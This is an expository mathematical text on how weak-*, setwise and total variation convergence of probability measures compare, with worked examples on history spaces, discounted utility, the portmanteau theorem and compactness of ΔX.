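The total variation distance lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 exactly when some event has probability 1 under one measure and 0 under the other. Many authors double it. In *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021), for instance, the distance between point masses at two different points is 2. Doubling does not affect convergence, but it matters when comparing numerical bounds.

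The doubled distance is the norm of μ − ν as a functional on C(X), which is the least upper bound of |μ(f) − ν(f)| over continuous functions f with ‖f‖ ≤ 1. Convergence in total variation therefore requires that for each ε > 0 there is a single N such that |μₙ(f) − μ(f)| < ε for all n ≥ N and all such f. Weak-* convergence allows N to depend on f.

Setwise convergence means that μₙ(E) converges to μ(E) for every event E, at a rate that may depend on E. The expected value of every bounded measurable function then converges too, since finite linear combinations of indicator functions approximate such a function uniformly. Convergence in total variation therefore implies setwise convergence, which implies weak-* convergence.

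Neither implication can be reversed. *Convergence of Probability Measures and Markov Decision Models with Incomplete Information* (Feinberg, Kasyanov and Zgurovsky, 2014) gives an example on the unit interval in which the probability of every interval converges but setwise convergence fails. The construction removes the open middle third of the interval, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. The measure μₙ spreads its probability evenly over the 2ⁿ pieces left after n rounds. These measures converge weak-* to a measure μ concentrated on the Cantor set, the set of points that no round removes. For every x, the probabilities that μₙ and μ give to the interval from 0 to x differ by at most 1/(3·2ⁿ), which is about 0.0003 for n = 10. But every μₙ gives the Cantor set probability 0, because the set has length 0, while μ gives it probability 1.

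Setwise convergence does not imply convergence in total variation. Let μ be the fair-coin measure on histories, and let μₙ be the same except that the symbol hₙ at step n is always 1. The event hₙ = 1 has probability 1 under μₙ and ½ under μ, and the total variation distance is exactly ½ for every n. But μₙ(E) converges to μ(E) for every event E. If E depends on finitely many symbols, then μₙ(E) = μ(E) for all large n. For a general E and any ε > 0, choose an event F that depends on finitely many symbols and differs from E by an event of μ-probability at most ε. Since μₙ(A) ≤ 2μ(A) for every event A, μₙ(E) and μₙ(F) differ by at most 2ε, so μₙ(E) is within 3ε of μ(E) for all large n.

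The differences μₙ − μ in this example are signed measures of norm 1 that converge weak-* to zero. *The Josefson–Nissenzweig theorem, Grothendieck property, and finitely supported measures on compact spaces* (Kąkol, Sobota and Zdomskyy, 2020) uses a similar construction in a short proof that every infinite compact space has such a sequence.

Setwise convergence is awkward to work with because no metric produces it, as *Finite Model Approximations for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes with Discounted Cost* (2017) points out. Length on the unit interval shows why. A setwise neighbourhood is defined by finitely many events and a tolerance, and the events divide the interval into finitely many pieces. If we pick one point in each piece of positive length and give it a probability equal to that length, the resulting measure agrees with length on all the chosen events. Every setwise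 neighbourhood of length therefore contains a measure concentrated on finitely many points. If a metric produced the topology, we could pick one such measure within distance 1/n of length for each n, and the sequence would converge to length. But the points used by all these measures form a countable set, which has length 0 but probability 1 under every measure in the sequence, so the sequence cannot converge setwise to length.

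### Point masses at 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, …

Let μₙ be the point mass at 1 − 10⁻ⁿ and μ the point mass at 1. For every continuous function f, μₙ(f) = f(1 − 10⁻ⁿ) converges to f(1) = μ(f), so μₙ converges weak-* to μ. For example, if f(x) = x², the expected values are 0.81, 0.9801, 0.998001 and so on, with limit 1.

The event {1} has probability 0 under every μₙ and 1 under μ, so the total variation distance between μₙ and μ is 1 for every n, and setwise convergence also fails. For each n, the continuous ramp max(0, 1 − 10ⁿ(1 − x)) has expected value 0 under μₙ and 1 under μ, but no single continuous function gives a difference of 1 for every n.

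Bertucci (2026) explains in *Analysis on spaces of measures* that total variation does not depend on the distances between points. Point masses at xₙ converge in total variation to the point mass at x only if xₙ = x from some n onwards. In the weak-* topology, they converge whenever xₙ converges to x.

### Environments that agree for 100 steps

An environment, together with a fixed way for the agent to act, determines a probability measure on histories. Suppose two environments give the same probabilities for the first 100 symbols, h₀ to h₉₉. From step 100 onwards, the first produces only 0s and the second only 1s. The event h₁₀₀ = 1 has probability 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second, so the total variation distance between their measures is 1.

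The discounted utility u hardly distinguishes them. The first 100 terms have the same expected value in both environments, and the later terms contribute either nothing or their full weight. The expected utilities therefore differ by

(1 − γ)(γ¹⁰⁰ + γ¹⁰¹ + …) = γ¹⁰⁰,

which is about 0.000027 for γ = 0.9. This is also an upper bound for any utility that replaces hₜ with a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on the symbols up to step t.

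Moving the point of divergence further into the future gives a convergent sequence. Let μ be the fair-coin measure, and let μₙ toss a fair coin for n steps and then produce only 0s. If f depends only on the first k symbols, then μₙ(f) = μ(f) for all n ≥ k, so μₙ converges weak-* to μ. But infinitely many 1s occur with probability 0 under every μₙ and with probability 1 under μ, so the total variation distance between μₙ and μ never falls below 1.

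The choice of γ does not affect the weak-* topology, but it does affect how many steps are needed for a good approximation. With γ = 0.999, agreement for 100 steps guarantees only that the expected utilities differ by at most 0.905. The environments must agree for about 10,500 steps to reduce this bound to 0.000027.

### Hypothesis classes that do not contain the truth

Infra-Bayesianism is intended for agents whose hypotheses do not include the true environment. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, an early exposition that its authors no longer recommend as an introduction, names this situation, called nonrealizability, as the main problem the theory addresses. The choice of the weak-* topology follows from this problem. A hypothesis close to the truth in total variation must give nearly the right probability to every event, however far in the future. In the weak-* topology,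 a class of hypotheses can approximate the truth if it contains hypotheses that predict well for longer and longer. An agent that discounts the future loses little if its hypothesis goes wrong only after a very long time.

This relaxes the requirement enough that a countable hypothesis class can have a member in every weak-* neighbourhood of every measure on histories. There are countably many histories with only finitely many 1s, and any history h is a limit of such histories, since we can keep its first n symbols and replace the rest with 0s. The corresponding point masses converge weak-* to the point mass at h. Finite mixtures of these point masses with rational weights are also countable, and they can match the prefix probabilities of any measure to any desired accuracy.

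In total variation, no countable class can do this. If a hypothesis ν is at distance less than ½ from the point mass at h, then ν({h}) > ½, which can hold for at most one history h. A countable class therefore comes within ½ of only countably many of the uncountably many point masses.

This argument concerns which hypotheses a class must contain. Showing that an agent will learn to rely on the one that predicts well requires a separate result about the learning process. The weak-* topology is also useful in proofs because ΔX is compact in it, but not in total variation when X is infinite.

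### Events that depend on the long run

Total variation distance bounds the error in the probability of every event, including events that we cannot decide from any finite history. Suppose one coin gives 1 with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.501. Over 100 independent tosses, the probabilities of any event differ by at most 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. But by the law of large numbers, the long-run frequency of 1s is 0.5 with probability 1 for the first coin and probability 0 for the second. The total variation distance on infinite histories is therefore 1 for any nonzero difference between the coins. As that difference shrinks to 0, the second coin's measure converges weak-* to the first's, even though the two measures still give probability 1 to different long-run frequencies.

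Total variation is the natural distance for asking whether two observers will eventually agree about the whole future. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a classical result of this kind in 1962. Let P and Q be the observers' beliefs about histories, and suppose that Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, meaning that every event with probability 0 under P also has probability 0 under Q. Let dₙ be the total variation distance between the observers' conditional probabilities for the entire future after they see the first n symbols. Then dₙ converges to 0 with Q-probability 1.

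QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* proves this with likelihood ratios. Let Zₙ be the probability of the observed prefix under Q divided by its probability under P. Zₙ converges to Z, the density of Q with respect to P. The expected value of dₙ under Q equals half the expected value of |Z − Zₙ| under P, which converges to 0. A further argument shows that dₙ itself converges to 0 on almost every history.

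Two observers can take much longer to agree about the whole future than about the next step. QuantEcon simulates two observers who initially assign heads probabilities of 1/9 and 8/9 and then watch tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.65. After 600 tosses, their probabilities for the next toss differ by about 0.011, but the total variation distance between their forecasts for the whole future is still 0.23. This distance equals the total variation distance between their beliefs about the coin's bias, because the long-run frequency of heads determines the bias exactly.

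Absolute continuity is a demanding condition. It holds if P is a mixture that gives Q positive weight, which is the realizable case. It fails if one observer believes the coin is fair and another believes it lands heads with probability 2/3. The post *understanding the merging of opinions with increasing* uses this example to show that two observers' beliefs may never get closer. At least one observer must then be wrong about the long-run frequency. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) extends this result to other forecasters, showing that either their forecasts become almost indistinguishable or the data show at least one of them to be inadequate. Lehrer and Smorodinsky (1996), in *Compatible Measures and Merging*, study a weaker form of agreement that concerns only events in the near future.

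### Decisions made after an observation

Total variation also has an advantage when an agent observes something before it acts. Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to incorrect priors in partially observed stochastic control*, give an example in which beliefs converge weak-* but the lowest achievable expected cost does not. An agent must estimate a number x in [0,1] and pays the squared error. With probability ½ it observes x itself, and with probability ½ it observes 0 whatever x is. Consider two beliefs about x:

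- Under μ, x is 0 or 1 with equal probability.
- Under μₙ, x is 1/n or 1 with equal probability.

The measures μₙ converge weak-* to μ. Under μ, an observation of 0 could mean that x is 0 or that the signal was lost, so the best estimate is 1/3 and the expected squared error is ½·(1/3)² + ¼·(2/3)² = 1/6. Under μₙ, an observation of 0 can only mean that the signal was lost, so the best estimate is halfway between 1/n and 1. The expected squared error is then (n − 1)²/(8n²), which converges to 1/8. The paper gives this limit as 3/16 because of an arithmetic slip, but it correctly concludes that the errors do not converge to 1/6. For large n, replacing 0 with 1/n barely changes the belief in the weak-* sense, but it makes the observation much more informative.

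This cannot happen in total variation. If costs lie between 0 and 1, the expected cost of any fixed policy differs between two beliefs by at most their total variation distance. The bound is the same for all policies, so it also holds for the lowest achievable cost.

Setwise convergence does not give such a uniform bound. In the earlier example, the coin is fair except that step n always produces a 1. If the agent can choose any one step k and receives 1 when hₖ = 1, the expected reward for each fixed k converges to ½ as n grows, but the agent can always obtain 1 by choosing k = n. *Robustness to incorrect system models in stochastic control* (2018) shows the same contrast for agents with an incorrect model of how their actions affect the environment. The optimal cost can fail to converge when the models converge setwise, but converges when they converge in total variation.

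Estimates from data often do not converge in total variation. Suppose an agent estimates the uniform distribution on [0,1] by the observed frequencies in n independent samples. With probability 1 the estimates converge weak-*, but each is concentrated on at most n points, so its total variation distance from the uniform distribution is always 1. Kara and Yüksel show that under additional assumptions about the observations, weak-* convergence is enough for the optimal cost to converge.

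### Weak, weak-* and strong convergence

Probabilists call weak-* convergence of probability measures "weak convergence". *Weak convergence of probability measures* (2013) notes that the corresponding topology is a weak-* topology in the terminology of functional analysis. Infra-Bayesian texts often follow the probabilists and write "the weak topology".

In functional analysis, "the weak topology" on measures means a topology stronger than weak-*. A sequence μₙ converges weakly to μ in this sense if F(μₙ) converges to F(μ) for every continuous linear functional F on the Banach space of signed measures with the total variation norm. These functionals include μ ↦ μ(f) for continuous f, but also μ ↦ μ(E) for every event E. *Talk:Convergence of measures* (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, 2012) uses the event (0,1) to separate the two topologies. The point masses at 1/n converge weak-* to the point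 mass at 0, but they don't converge weakly in the Banach-space sense, because they give (0,1) probability 1 for every n ≥ 2 and the point mass at 0 gives it probability 0.

Kąkol and colleagues note that for sequences of measures on a compact space, Banach-space weak convergence is the same as setwise convergence. The topologies still differ, because some of the functionals F cannot be written as F(μ) = μ(φ) for any function φ on X. Bertucci gives an example on the unit interval, where F(μ) is the mass of the part of μ that is concentrated on a set of length 0. Such a φ would have to equal 1 everywhere, because F is 1 on every point mass. But then F would also be 1 on the length measure, and it is 0 there.

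The word "strong" is ambiguous too. Some probabilists use it for setwise convergence, while functional analysts use it for convergence in norm, which here is the total variation norm.

### Which notion to use

| Task | Suitable notion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing expected values of a continuous utility | Weak-* | It guarantees convergence for each continuous function |
| Approximating an environment outside the hypothesis class | Weak-* | Good predictions for longer and longer are enough |
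| Estimating a belief from samples | Weak-* | Observed frequencies converge with probability 1 |
| Finding limits of arbitrary sequences of beliefs | Weak-* | ΔX is compact |
| Following the probability of each event separately | Setwise | It covers events with discontinuous indicators |
| Comparing forecasts of the whole future | Total variation | One bound covers all events, including long-run frequencies |
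| Bounding the loss from a wrong belief for all policies at once | Total variation | The bound does not depend on the policy |

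## Checking that a sequence of beliefs converges

To show that a sequence μₙ in ΔX converges weak-* to μ, it is enough to check the integrals of a family of continuous functions whose linear combinations approximate all the others. On the history space, for example, it is enough to check that the probability of every finite prefix converges to its probability under μ. The portmanteau theorem restates weak-* convergence in terms of the probabilities of events and identifies a large class of events whose probabilities must converge.

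### Reducing the check to test functions

Let T be a family of continuous functions on X that includes the constant 1 and whose linear combinations are dense in C(X). That is, for every continuous f and every ε > 0, some finite linear combination g of members of T satisfies ‖f − g‖ ≤ ε. If μₙ(t) converges to μ(t) for every t in T, then μₙ converges weak-* to μ.

To prove this, fix f and ε, and choose g with ‖f − g‖ ≤ ε/3. Then

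|μₙ(f) − μ(f)| ≤ |μₙ(f) − μₙ(g)| + |μₙ(g) − μ(g)| + |μ(g) − μ(f)|.

The first and last terms are each at most ε/3, because the expected value of f − g under any probability measure is at most ‖f − g‖ in absolute value. In the middle term, g is a fixed combination of finitely many test functions, so μₙ(g) converges to μ(g) by linearity. So for some N, the middle term is below ε/3 for all n ≥ N, and the whole sum is below ε.

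The bound on the first term requires the total masses to stay bounded. On the history space, let νₙ be n times the difference between the point mass at the history whose only 1 is at step n and the point mass at 000…. If g depends on only finitely many symbols, then νₙ(g) = 0 for all large n. Now let f(h) = 1/√(t + 1), where t is the first step at which h has a 1, and let f(000…) = 0. This function is continuous, but νₙ(f) = n/√(n + 1) grows without bound.

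We can prove convergence without knowing the limit in advance. If μₙ(t) converges for each t in T, the same estimate, with μₘ in place of μ, shows that μₙ(f) is a Cauchy sequence for every continuous f. Its limit L(f) is linear and positive in f, and L(1) = 1, so by the Riesz–Markov theorem L is the expectation under some probability measure, and μₙ converges to that measure.

If the linear combinations of T are not dense, the test can fail. The Hahn–Banach theorem then gives a nonzero signed measure that assigns 0 to every function in T. Since 1 is in T, the measure's positive and negative parts have the same mass, and dividing them by that mass gives two different probability measures that agree on T. The constant sequence equal to the first passes the test for convergence to the second but does not converge to it.

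*On convergence determining and separating classes of functions* distinguishes between separating and convergence-determining families of test functions. A family is separating if any two different measures give different integrals for at least one function in it. It is convergence determining if convergence of the integrals of all its functions implies weak convergence of the measures. The arguments above show that the two properties coincide for continuous test functions on a compact space. Sergey Lototsky's *Summary of Convergence for Probability Measures* (2026) notes that they can differ on other spaces.

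*Notes on "Convergence of Probability Measures" by Billingsly* gives an example on the space of continuous paths on [0,1] with the sup norm, which is not compact. Events that depend on a path's values at only finitely many times are enough to distinguish any two measures there. Let fₙ be a path that is 0 at time 0, spikes to height 1 at time 1/n, and is 0 from time 2/n onwards. For any finite set of times, fₙ is 0 at all of them once n is large enough, so the point mass at fₙ then gives every event that depends only on those times the same probability as the point mass at the zero path. But fₙ stays at distance 1 from the zero path, so the point masses do not converge.

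### Three test families

A function f is K-Lipschitz if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K·d(x, y) for all x and y. The discounted utility u, for example, is 1-Lipschitz. On any compact metric space the Lipschitz functions are dense in C(X). To approximate a continuous function f, let

f_K(x) = the minimum over y of f(y) + K·d(x, y).

This function is K-Lipschitz, and f_K ≤ f, as taking y = x shows. If y attains the minimum, then K·d(x, y) ≤ f(x) − f(y) ≤ 2‖f‖, so y lies within 2‖f‖/K of x. The error f(x) − f_K(x) is at most f(x) − f(y), which is uniformly small for large K because f is uniformly continuous. Mathlib's *Characterizations of weak convergence of finite measures and probability measures* contains a computer-checked proof that bounded Lipschitz functions suffice, without assuming that the space is compact.

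For a particular limit, we may need far fewer functions. If μ is the point mass at x₀, the single function d(x, x₀) is enough, because every K-Lipschitz f satisfies

|μₙ(f) − f(x₀)| ≤ K·μₙ(d(x, x₀)).

On the unit interval, μₙ therefore converges to the point mass at 0 exactly when its mean converges to 0.

Polynomials are dense in the continuous functions on [0,1] by a theorem of Karl Weierstrass. The powers 1, x, x², … are thus a test family, and μₙ converges to μ if every moment μₙ(xᵏ) converges to μ(xᵏ). Sergei Bernstein proved the theorem using coin tosses. Toss a coin with probability x of heads m times, and evaluate f at the fraction of heads. The expected result is

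f(0)·p₀(x) + f(1/m)·p₁(x) + … + f(1)·p_m(x),

where p_j(x) is the probability of j heads, a polynomial in x. The fraction of heads has mean x and a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√m). If f is 1-Lipschitz, this polynomial is therefore within 1/(2√m) of f, which is 0.05 for m = 100. Since Lipschitz functions are dense, so are polynomials. The coefficients of the polynomial can be enormous, however, and they multiply any errors in the moments. Agreement of the first hundred moments to a few decimal places says little about μₙ(f).

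The Stone–Weierstrass theorem extends this to other compact metric spaces. A family of continuous functions that contains the constants and is closed under linear combinations and products is dense exactly when, for any two different points, some member takes different values at them. Pain (2026), in *Convergence of probability measures and limit theorems*, applies the theorem to the functions d(x, xᵢ), where x₁, x₂, … is a countable dense set of points. The constant 1 and the finite products of these functions form a countable family, so countably many tests are always enough.

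On the history space, the natural test functions are the indicators of cylinder sets. Their linear combinations are the functions of finitely many symbols, which are dense. If the probability of every finite prefix converges, then μₙ converges weak-*. For a 1-Lipschitz function f, the three-part estimate also gives an explicit error bound. Choose a length k, and let g take, on each cylinder with a prefix of length k, the midpoint of the range of f there. Since f varies by at most γᵏ on such a cylinder, ‖f − g‖ ≤ γᵏ/2. Any two histories are at most 1 apart, so the values of g also differ by at most 1. Hence

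|μₙ(f) − μ(f)| ≤ γᵏ + Dₖ,

where Dₖ is the total variation distance between the distributions of the first k symbols under μₙ and μ.

*Thermodynamic Formalism for Generalized Countable Markov Shifts* (2021) notes that convergence on cylinders also suffices for standard shift spaces with infinitely many symbols, as long as the limit is a probability measure. In these spaces, the prefix probabilities can instead converge to those of a measure with total mass below 1, as in *Non-compact spaces of invariant measures* (2025).

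### The portmanteau theorem

The limsup of a bounded sequence of numbers is the largest limit of any of its subsequences, and the liminf is the smallest. The boundary ∂A of an event A consists of the points that are limits both of points in A and of points outside A. The interior of A is A without its boundary, and the closure is A together with its boundary. For probability measures μₙ and μ on a compact metric space, the following conditions are equivalent:

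1. μₙ(f) → μ(f) for every continuous function f.
2. limsup μₙ(F) ≤ μ(F) for every closed set F.
3. liminf μₙ(G) ≥ μ(G) for every open set G.
4. μₙ(A) → μ(A) for every event A with μ(∂A) = 0.

Patrick Billingsley named the portmanteau theorem in 1968. According to *A Self-Contained Proof of the Portmanteau Theorem* (Smith, 2026), the name refers to a large travelling bag, since the theorem packs several equivalent definitions into one. The connection with open and closed sets goes back to A. D. Alexandroff in 1943.

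To derive the second condition from the first, take a non-empty closed set F and the ramps r_k(x) = max(0, 1 − k·d(x, F)) from the proof of uniqueness. Each ramp is continuous and equals 1 on F, so μₙ(F) ≤ μₙ(r_k). Letting n grow, we get

limsup μₙ(F) ≤ μ(r_k) for every k.

As in that proof, μ(r_k) converges to μ(F) as k grows, and the second condition follows.

The third condition is the second one applied to complements. The complement F of an open set G is closed, and μₙ(G) = 1 − μₙ(F), so an upper bound on the probability of F gives a lower bound on the probability of G.

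For the fourth condition, let A be an event with μ(∂A) = 0, and write A° for its interior and Ā for its closure. The interior is open and the closure is closed, so

μ(A°) ≤ liminf μₙ(A°) ≤ liminf μₙ(A) ≤ limsup μₙ(A) ≤ limsup μₙ(Ā) ≤ μ(Ā).

The two ends differ by μ(∂A) = 0. All the numbers are therefore equal, and μₙ(A) converges to μ(A).

It remains to return from the fourth condition to the first. Let f be continuous, with values between 0 and 1. The events f = t, for different t, are disjoint, so at most m of them can have μ-probability 1/m or more. At most countably many therefore have positive probability. Avoiding these values of t, choose levels t₀ < t₁ < … < t_m that are at most ε apart, with t₀ < 0 and t_m > 1. Let g equal tᵢ wherever tᵢ < f ≤ tᵢ₊₁. A boundary point of the event tᵢ < f ≤ tᵢ₊₁ must satisfy f = tᵢ or f = tᵢ₊₁, so the boundary has probability 0. By the fourth condition,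 the probabilities of these events converge, and hence μₙ(g) converges to μ(g). The function g is not continuous, but it is within ε of f everywhere, so the three-part estimate gives

|μₙ(f) − μ(f)| ≤ 2ε + |μₙ(g) − μ(g)|.

Since ε is arbitrary, μₙ(f) converges to μ(f). Pain and *Weak convergence of probability measures* instead write μ(f) as the integral over t of the probability that f exceeds t and take the limit inside the integral.

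The inequalities in the second and third conditions can be strict. For the point masses at 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, …, the probability of the closed set {1} jumps from 0 to 1 in the limit, and the probability of the open set [0,1) drops from 1 to 0. A closed set can gain probability in the limit but cannot lose any. On the history space, this applies to all safety events, since they are closed, including the event that no 1 ever occurs.

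Cylinders are both open and closed, as *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (2026) notes, so their boundaries are empty. Convergence of all prefix probabilities is therefore necessary for weak-* convergence, as well as sufficient.

The theorem also gives a test that uses events instead of functions. *Weak convergence of probability measures* proves that, on a space with a countable dense subset, μₙ converges to μ if μₙ(A) converges to μ(A) for every A in a family with two properties:

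- The intersection of any two members is again a member.
- Every point has arbitrarily small neighbourhoods in the family.

By the inclusion–exclusion formula, the probabilities of finite unions of members also converge. Finite unions inside an open set G can have μ-probability as close to μ(G) as we like, which gives the third condition. Cylinders, together with the empty set, form such a family. On the unit interval, the theorem gives the classical test with distribution functions: μₙ converges to μ exactly when μₙ([0,t]) converges to μ([0,t]) for every t with μ({t}) = 0.

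### Uniform measures on finer and finer grids

Let μₙ give probability 1/n to each of the points 1/n, 2/n, …, 1, and let μ be length on the unit interval. The mean of x² under μₙ is

(1² + 2² + … + n²)/n³ = (n + 1)(2n + 1)/(6n²).

This is 0.385 for n = 10 and 0.338 for n = 100, and the limit is 1/3, the mean of x² under μ.

To prove convergence, we must check all the moments. The kth moment of μₙ is the sum of (j/n)ᵏ/n over j = 1, …, n, which is a Riemann sum for the integral of xᵏ. Because xᵏ is increasing, the sum lies between 1/(k + 1) and 1/(k + 1) + 1/n. Every moment of μₙ therefore converges to the corresponding moment of μ, so μₙ converges weak-* to μ. *Notes on "Convergence of Probability Measures" by Billingsly* applies Riemann sums directly to every continuous function. That argument also covers unequally spaced point masses, as long as the fraction of points in each interval converges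 to the interval's length.

For a K-Lipschitz function, the expected value under μₙ differs from its limit by at most K/(2n). Spreading the probability at each k/n evenly over the interval from (k − 1)/n to k/n gives the limiting measure, and the average distance moved is 1/(2n). The function f(x) = x attains the bound for K = 1, since its mean is 1/2 + 1/(2n) under μₙ and 1/2 under the limiting measure.

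The fourth condition of the portmanteau theorem applies to every interval, because an interval's boundary has at most two points and so has probability 0 under μ. The probability of [0,1/2] under μₙ is 5/11, or about 0.455, for n = 11 and 50/101, or about 0.495, for n = 101. The condition does not apply to the set of rationals, which has probability 1 under every μₙ because every grid point is rational, but probability 0 under μ because it is countable. Every point of the interval is a limit both of rationals and of irrationals, so the boundary of this set is the whole interval, which has μ-probability 1.

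### Coins that are less and less biased

Now let μₙ describe independent tosses of a coin that gives 1 (heads) with probability ½ + 1/n, for n ≥ 3, and let μ be the fair-coin measure. A prefix with j ones and k − j zeros has probability

(½ + 1/n)ʲ(½ − 1/n)ᵏ⁻ʲ

under μₙ. For a fixed prefix this converges to 2⁻ᵏ as n grows, so μₙ converges weak-* to μ. At a bias of 0.51, for example, ten heads in a row have probability 0.00119, compared with 0.00098 for the fair coin. At a bias of 0.501 the probability is 0.000996.

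The agreement is not uniform over prefixes of all lengths. The probability that the first k tosses are all heads is (1 + 2/n)ᵏ times as large under μₙ as under μ. For a bias of 0.51, this factor is 1.22 for ten heads and 7.24 for a hundred. By the law of large numbers, the event that the long-run frequency of heads is ½ has probability 1 under μ and 0 under every μₙ, so μₙ and μ are mutually singular, like the earlier pair of coins. Every finite prefix has some continuations in this event and others outside it, so the event's boundary is the whole history space, and the difference in its probabilities does not prevent weak-* convergence.

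The number of tosses we need to tell the coins apart depends on n. For a bias of 0.51, the total variation distance between the distributions of the first k tosses is about 0.08 for k = 100, 0.25 for k = 1,000 and 0.68 for k = 10,000. For a bias of 0.501, it takes about a million tosses to reach 0.68.

An agent that discounts the future is much less affected. With γ = 0.9 and a 0.51 probability of heads, the distance over 44 tosses is about 0.053, so the earlier bound γᵏ + Dₖ, which holds for every 1-Lipschitz utility, is about 0.063. The expected value of the discounted utility u equals the probability of heads, so it changes by only 0.01.

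### Common mistakes

One mistake is to test an event whose boundary has positive μ-probability. The event's probabilities may then converge to the wrong number or fail to converge. For example, the point masses at ½ + (−1)ⁿ/n for n ≥ 2 converge to the point mass at ½, but the event [0,½] has probability 1 when n is odd and 0 when n is even. This is consistent with weak-* convergence because the boundary point ½ has probability 1 in the limit. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) illustrates the same problem with the event {0}, whose probability is 0 along a sequence and 1 in the limit.

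We can usually avoid a charged boundary by moving a threshold slightly. In this example, the event [0,0.51] has probability 1 for every n ≥ 100 and in the limit. More generally, the sets of points within distance r of a given event have disjoint boundaries for different r, so only countably many values of r give a charged boundary. Mathlib includes a proof that any interval of positive r contains a value that doesn't.

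Testing too few functions can make a sequence appear to converge when it does not. Let ν give probability ½ to each of the points ½ − 1/√12 and ½ + 1/√12, which are about 0.211 and 0.789. Its first three moments are ½, ⅓ and ¼, the same as those of the uniform distribution on the unit interval. A sequence that alternates between ν and the uniform distribution therefore has a constant mean, variance and third moment. But it does not converge, because its fourth moment alternates between about 0.194 and 0.2.

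On the history space, we must check the joint probabilities of the symbols in each prefix. The corresponding mistake is to check each time step separately, since the probabilities of individual symbols do not determine the joint probabilities. For example, if one fair toss determines every symbol in the history, so that all symbols are equal, each symbol is 1 with probability ½, just as with independent fair tosses. But the prefix 11 has probability ½, whereas with independent tosses it has probability ¼.

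A third mistake is to assume that one rate of convergence holds for all functions. In the three-part estimate, N depends on f through the choice of g. When μₙ is the uniform measure on the nth grid, the function |sin(πnx)| is continuous with norm 1 and vanishes at every grid point, so its expected value under μₙ is 0. Its expected value under μ is 2/π, or about 0.637, for every n. The error stays at 2/π because the function changes with n.

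For a fixed K, the integrals of all K-Lipschitz functions converge at a common rate. Given any ε > 0, finitely many of these functions approximate all the others to within ε, up to an additive constant, so we can use the largest of their thresholds N. For the grids, the error is at most K/(2n). The function |sin(πnx)| has Lipschitz constant πn, so its bound is π/2 for every n, which is useless.

The same problem arises if an agent's discount factor changes along with its beliefs. Under the earlier measures μₙ, the first n symbols are fair coin tosses and all later symbols are 0. The expected utility under μₙ falls short of the fair-coin value of ½ by γⁿ/2. For γ = 0.9 and n = 100, the shortfall is about 0.000013. If we instead set γ = 1 − 1/n, the shortfall is 0.183 for n = 100 and converges to 1/(2e), about 0.184, even though μₙ converges weak-* to the fair-coin measure.

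## Taking limits of beliefs and proving that a best choice exists

If X is a compact metric space, then ΔX is weak-* compact, so every sequence of measures in ΔX has a subsequence that converges weak-* to a measure in ΔX. This lets us prove that a best choice exists without computing it. We take a sequence of choices whose expected utilities approach the least upper bound, pass to a convergent subsequence, and check that its limit attains the bound.

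### Extracting a convergent subsequence

Let μ₁, μ₂, … be any sequence in ΔX, and let f₁, f₂, … be a countable dense set of continuous functions. Such a set exists because some countable family of test functions has dense linear combinations, and the combinations with rational coefficients are countable and still dense.

The expected values μₙ(f₁) all lie between −‖f₁‖ and ‖f₁‖, so they converge along some subsequence of the measures. From this subsequence we choose a further one along which the expected values of f₂ also converge, then a further one for f₃, and so on. We then form a diagonal sequence whose kth term is the kth measure of the kth subsequence. For every k, the diagonal sequence is contained in the kth subsequence from its kth term onwards, so the expected values of f_k converge along it.

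As we saw when checking convergence, the expected value of every other continuous function f then also converges to some limit L(f). By the Riesz–Markov theorem, L is the expectation under a probability measure μ, so the diagonal sequence converges weak-* to μ.

Without that theorem, we would have a number L(f) for each continuous function f but no measure. When Dillies (2024) asked in *Compactness of probability measures* how to formalise the result in Lean, Sébastien Gouëzel replied that the general version needs the Riesz representation theorem.

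The theorem is not needed if every μₙ is concentrated on at most 100 points. *Compactify No More?*, a short note on compactness proofs, observes that we can then choose a subsequence along which the positions and weights of the points all converge. For general measures, the note considers listing the probability of every Borel set and taking a limit point of these lists. The result is finitely additive but may not be countably additive. For the point masses at 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, …, each of the intervals [0,0.9), [0.9,0.99), [0.99,0.999), … has limiting probability 0, while their union [0,1) has limiting probability 1. The limits of the expected values of continuous functions do determine a measure, the point mass at 1.

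### Limits of prefix probabilities

On the history space, we can apply the diagonal argument to the probabilities of finite prefixes. There are countably many prefixes, and each probability lies between 0 and 1, so along some subsequence the probability of every prefix w converges to a number p(w). The rule

p(w) = p(w0) + p(w1)

involves only three numbers, so it survives in the limit, and the empty prefix still has probability 1. As we saw when recovering measures on the history space, such an assignment determines exactly one probability measure.

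For example, let μₙ be the point mass at the history that lists the binary digits of n from last to first, followed by zeros. The number 6, which is 110 in binary, gives the history 011000…. μₙ does not converge, because the first symbol is 0 for even n and 1 for odd n. It converges to the point mass at 000… along n = 2, 4, 8, 16, …, and to the point mass at 111… along n = 1, 3, 7, 15, …. The point mass at any history is the limit of some subsequence, so compactness guarantees that a subsequence has a limit but does not determine which one.

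If every convergent subsequence has the same limit μ, the whole sequence converges to μ. Otherwise, some continuous function f and some ε > 0 would satisfy |μₙ(f) − μ(f)| ≥ ε for infinitely many n. By compactness, some subsequence of these μₙ would converge, and its limit could not be μ. Lyons proves a version of this for measures on the real line.

This can make convergence easy to check. Suppose a sequence of probability measures on the unit interval has means converging to ½ and expected values of x² converging to ¼. Any limit of a subsequence has mean ½ and variance 0, so it is the point mass at ½. The whole sequence therefore converges to that point mass.

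### The Banach–Alaoglu theorem

The general form of this result is the Banach–Alaoglu theorem. It states that for any normed space V, the closed unit ball of the dual space, which consists of the linear functionals L on V with |L(f)| ≤ ‖f‖ for every f, is weak-* compact. In 1912, Eduard Helly proved an early case for continuous functions on an interval. Stefan Banach proved the version for separable spaces (those with a countable dense set) in 1932, and Leonidas Alaoglu published the general proof in 1940.

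The proof treats L as a list of its values L(f), one for each f in V. Each value lies in the interval from −‖f‖ to ‖f‖. By Tychonoff's theorem, the product of any family of compact spaces is compact, even if the family is uncountable, so the set of all such lists is compact. Each instance of the rule L(af + bg) = aL(f) + bL(g) involves only three entries of the list, so the lists that satisfy every instance form a closed subset of this compact set, and that subset is therefore compact.

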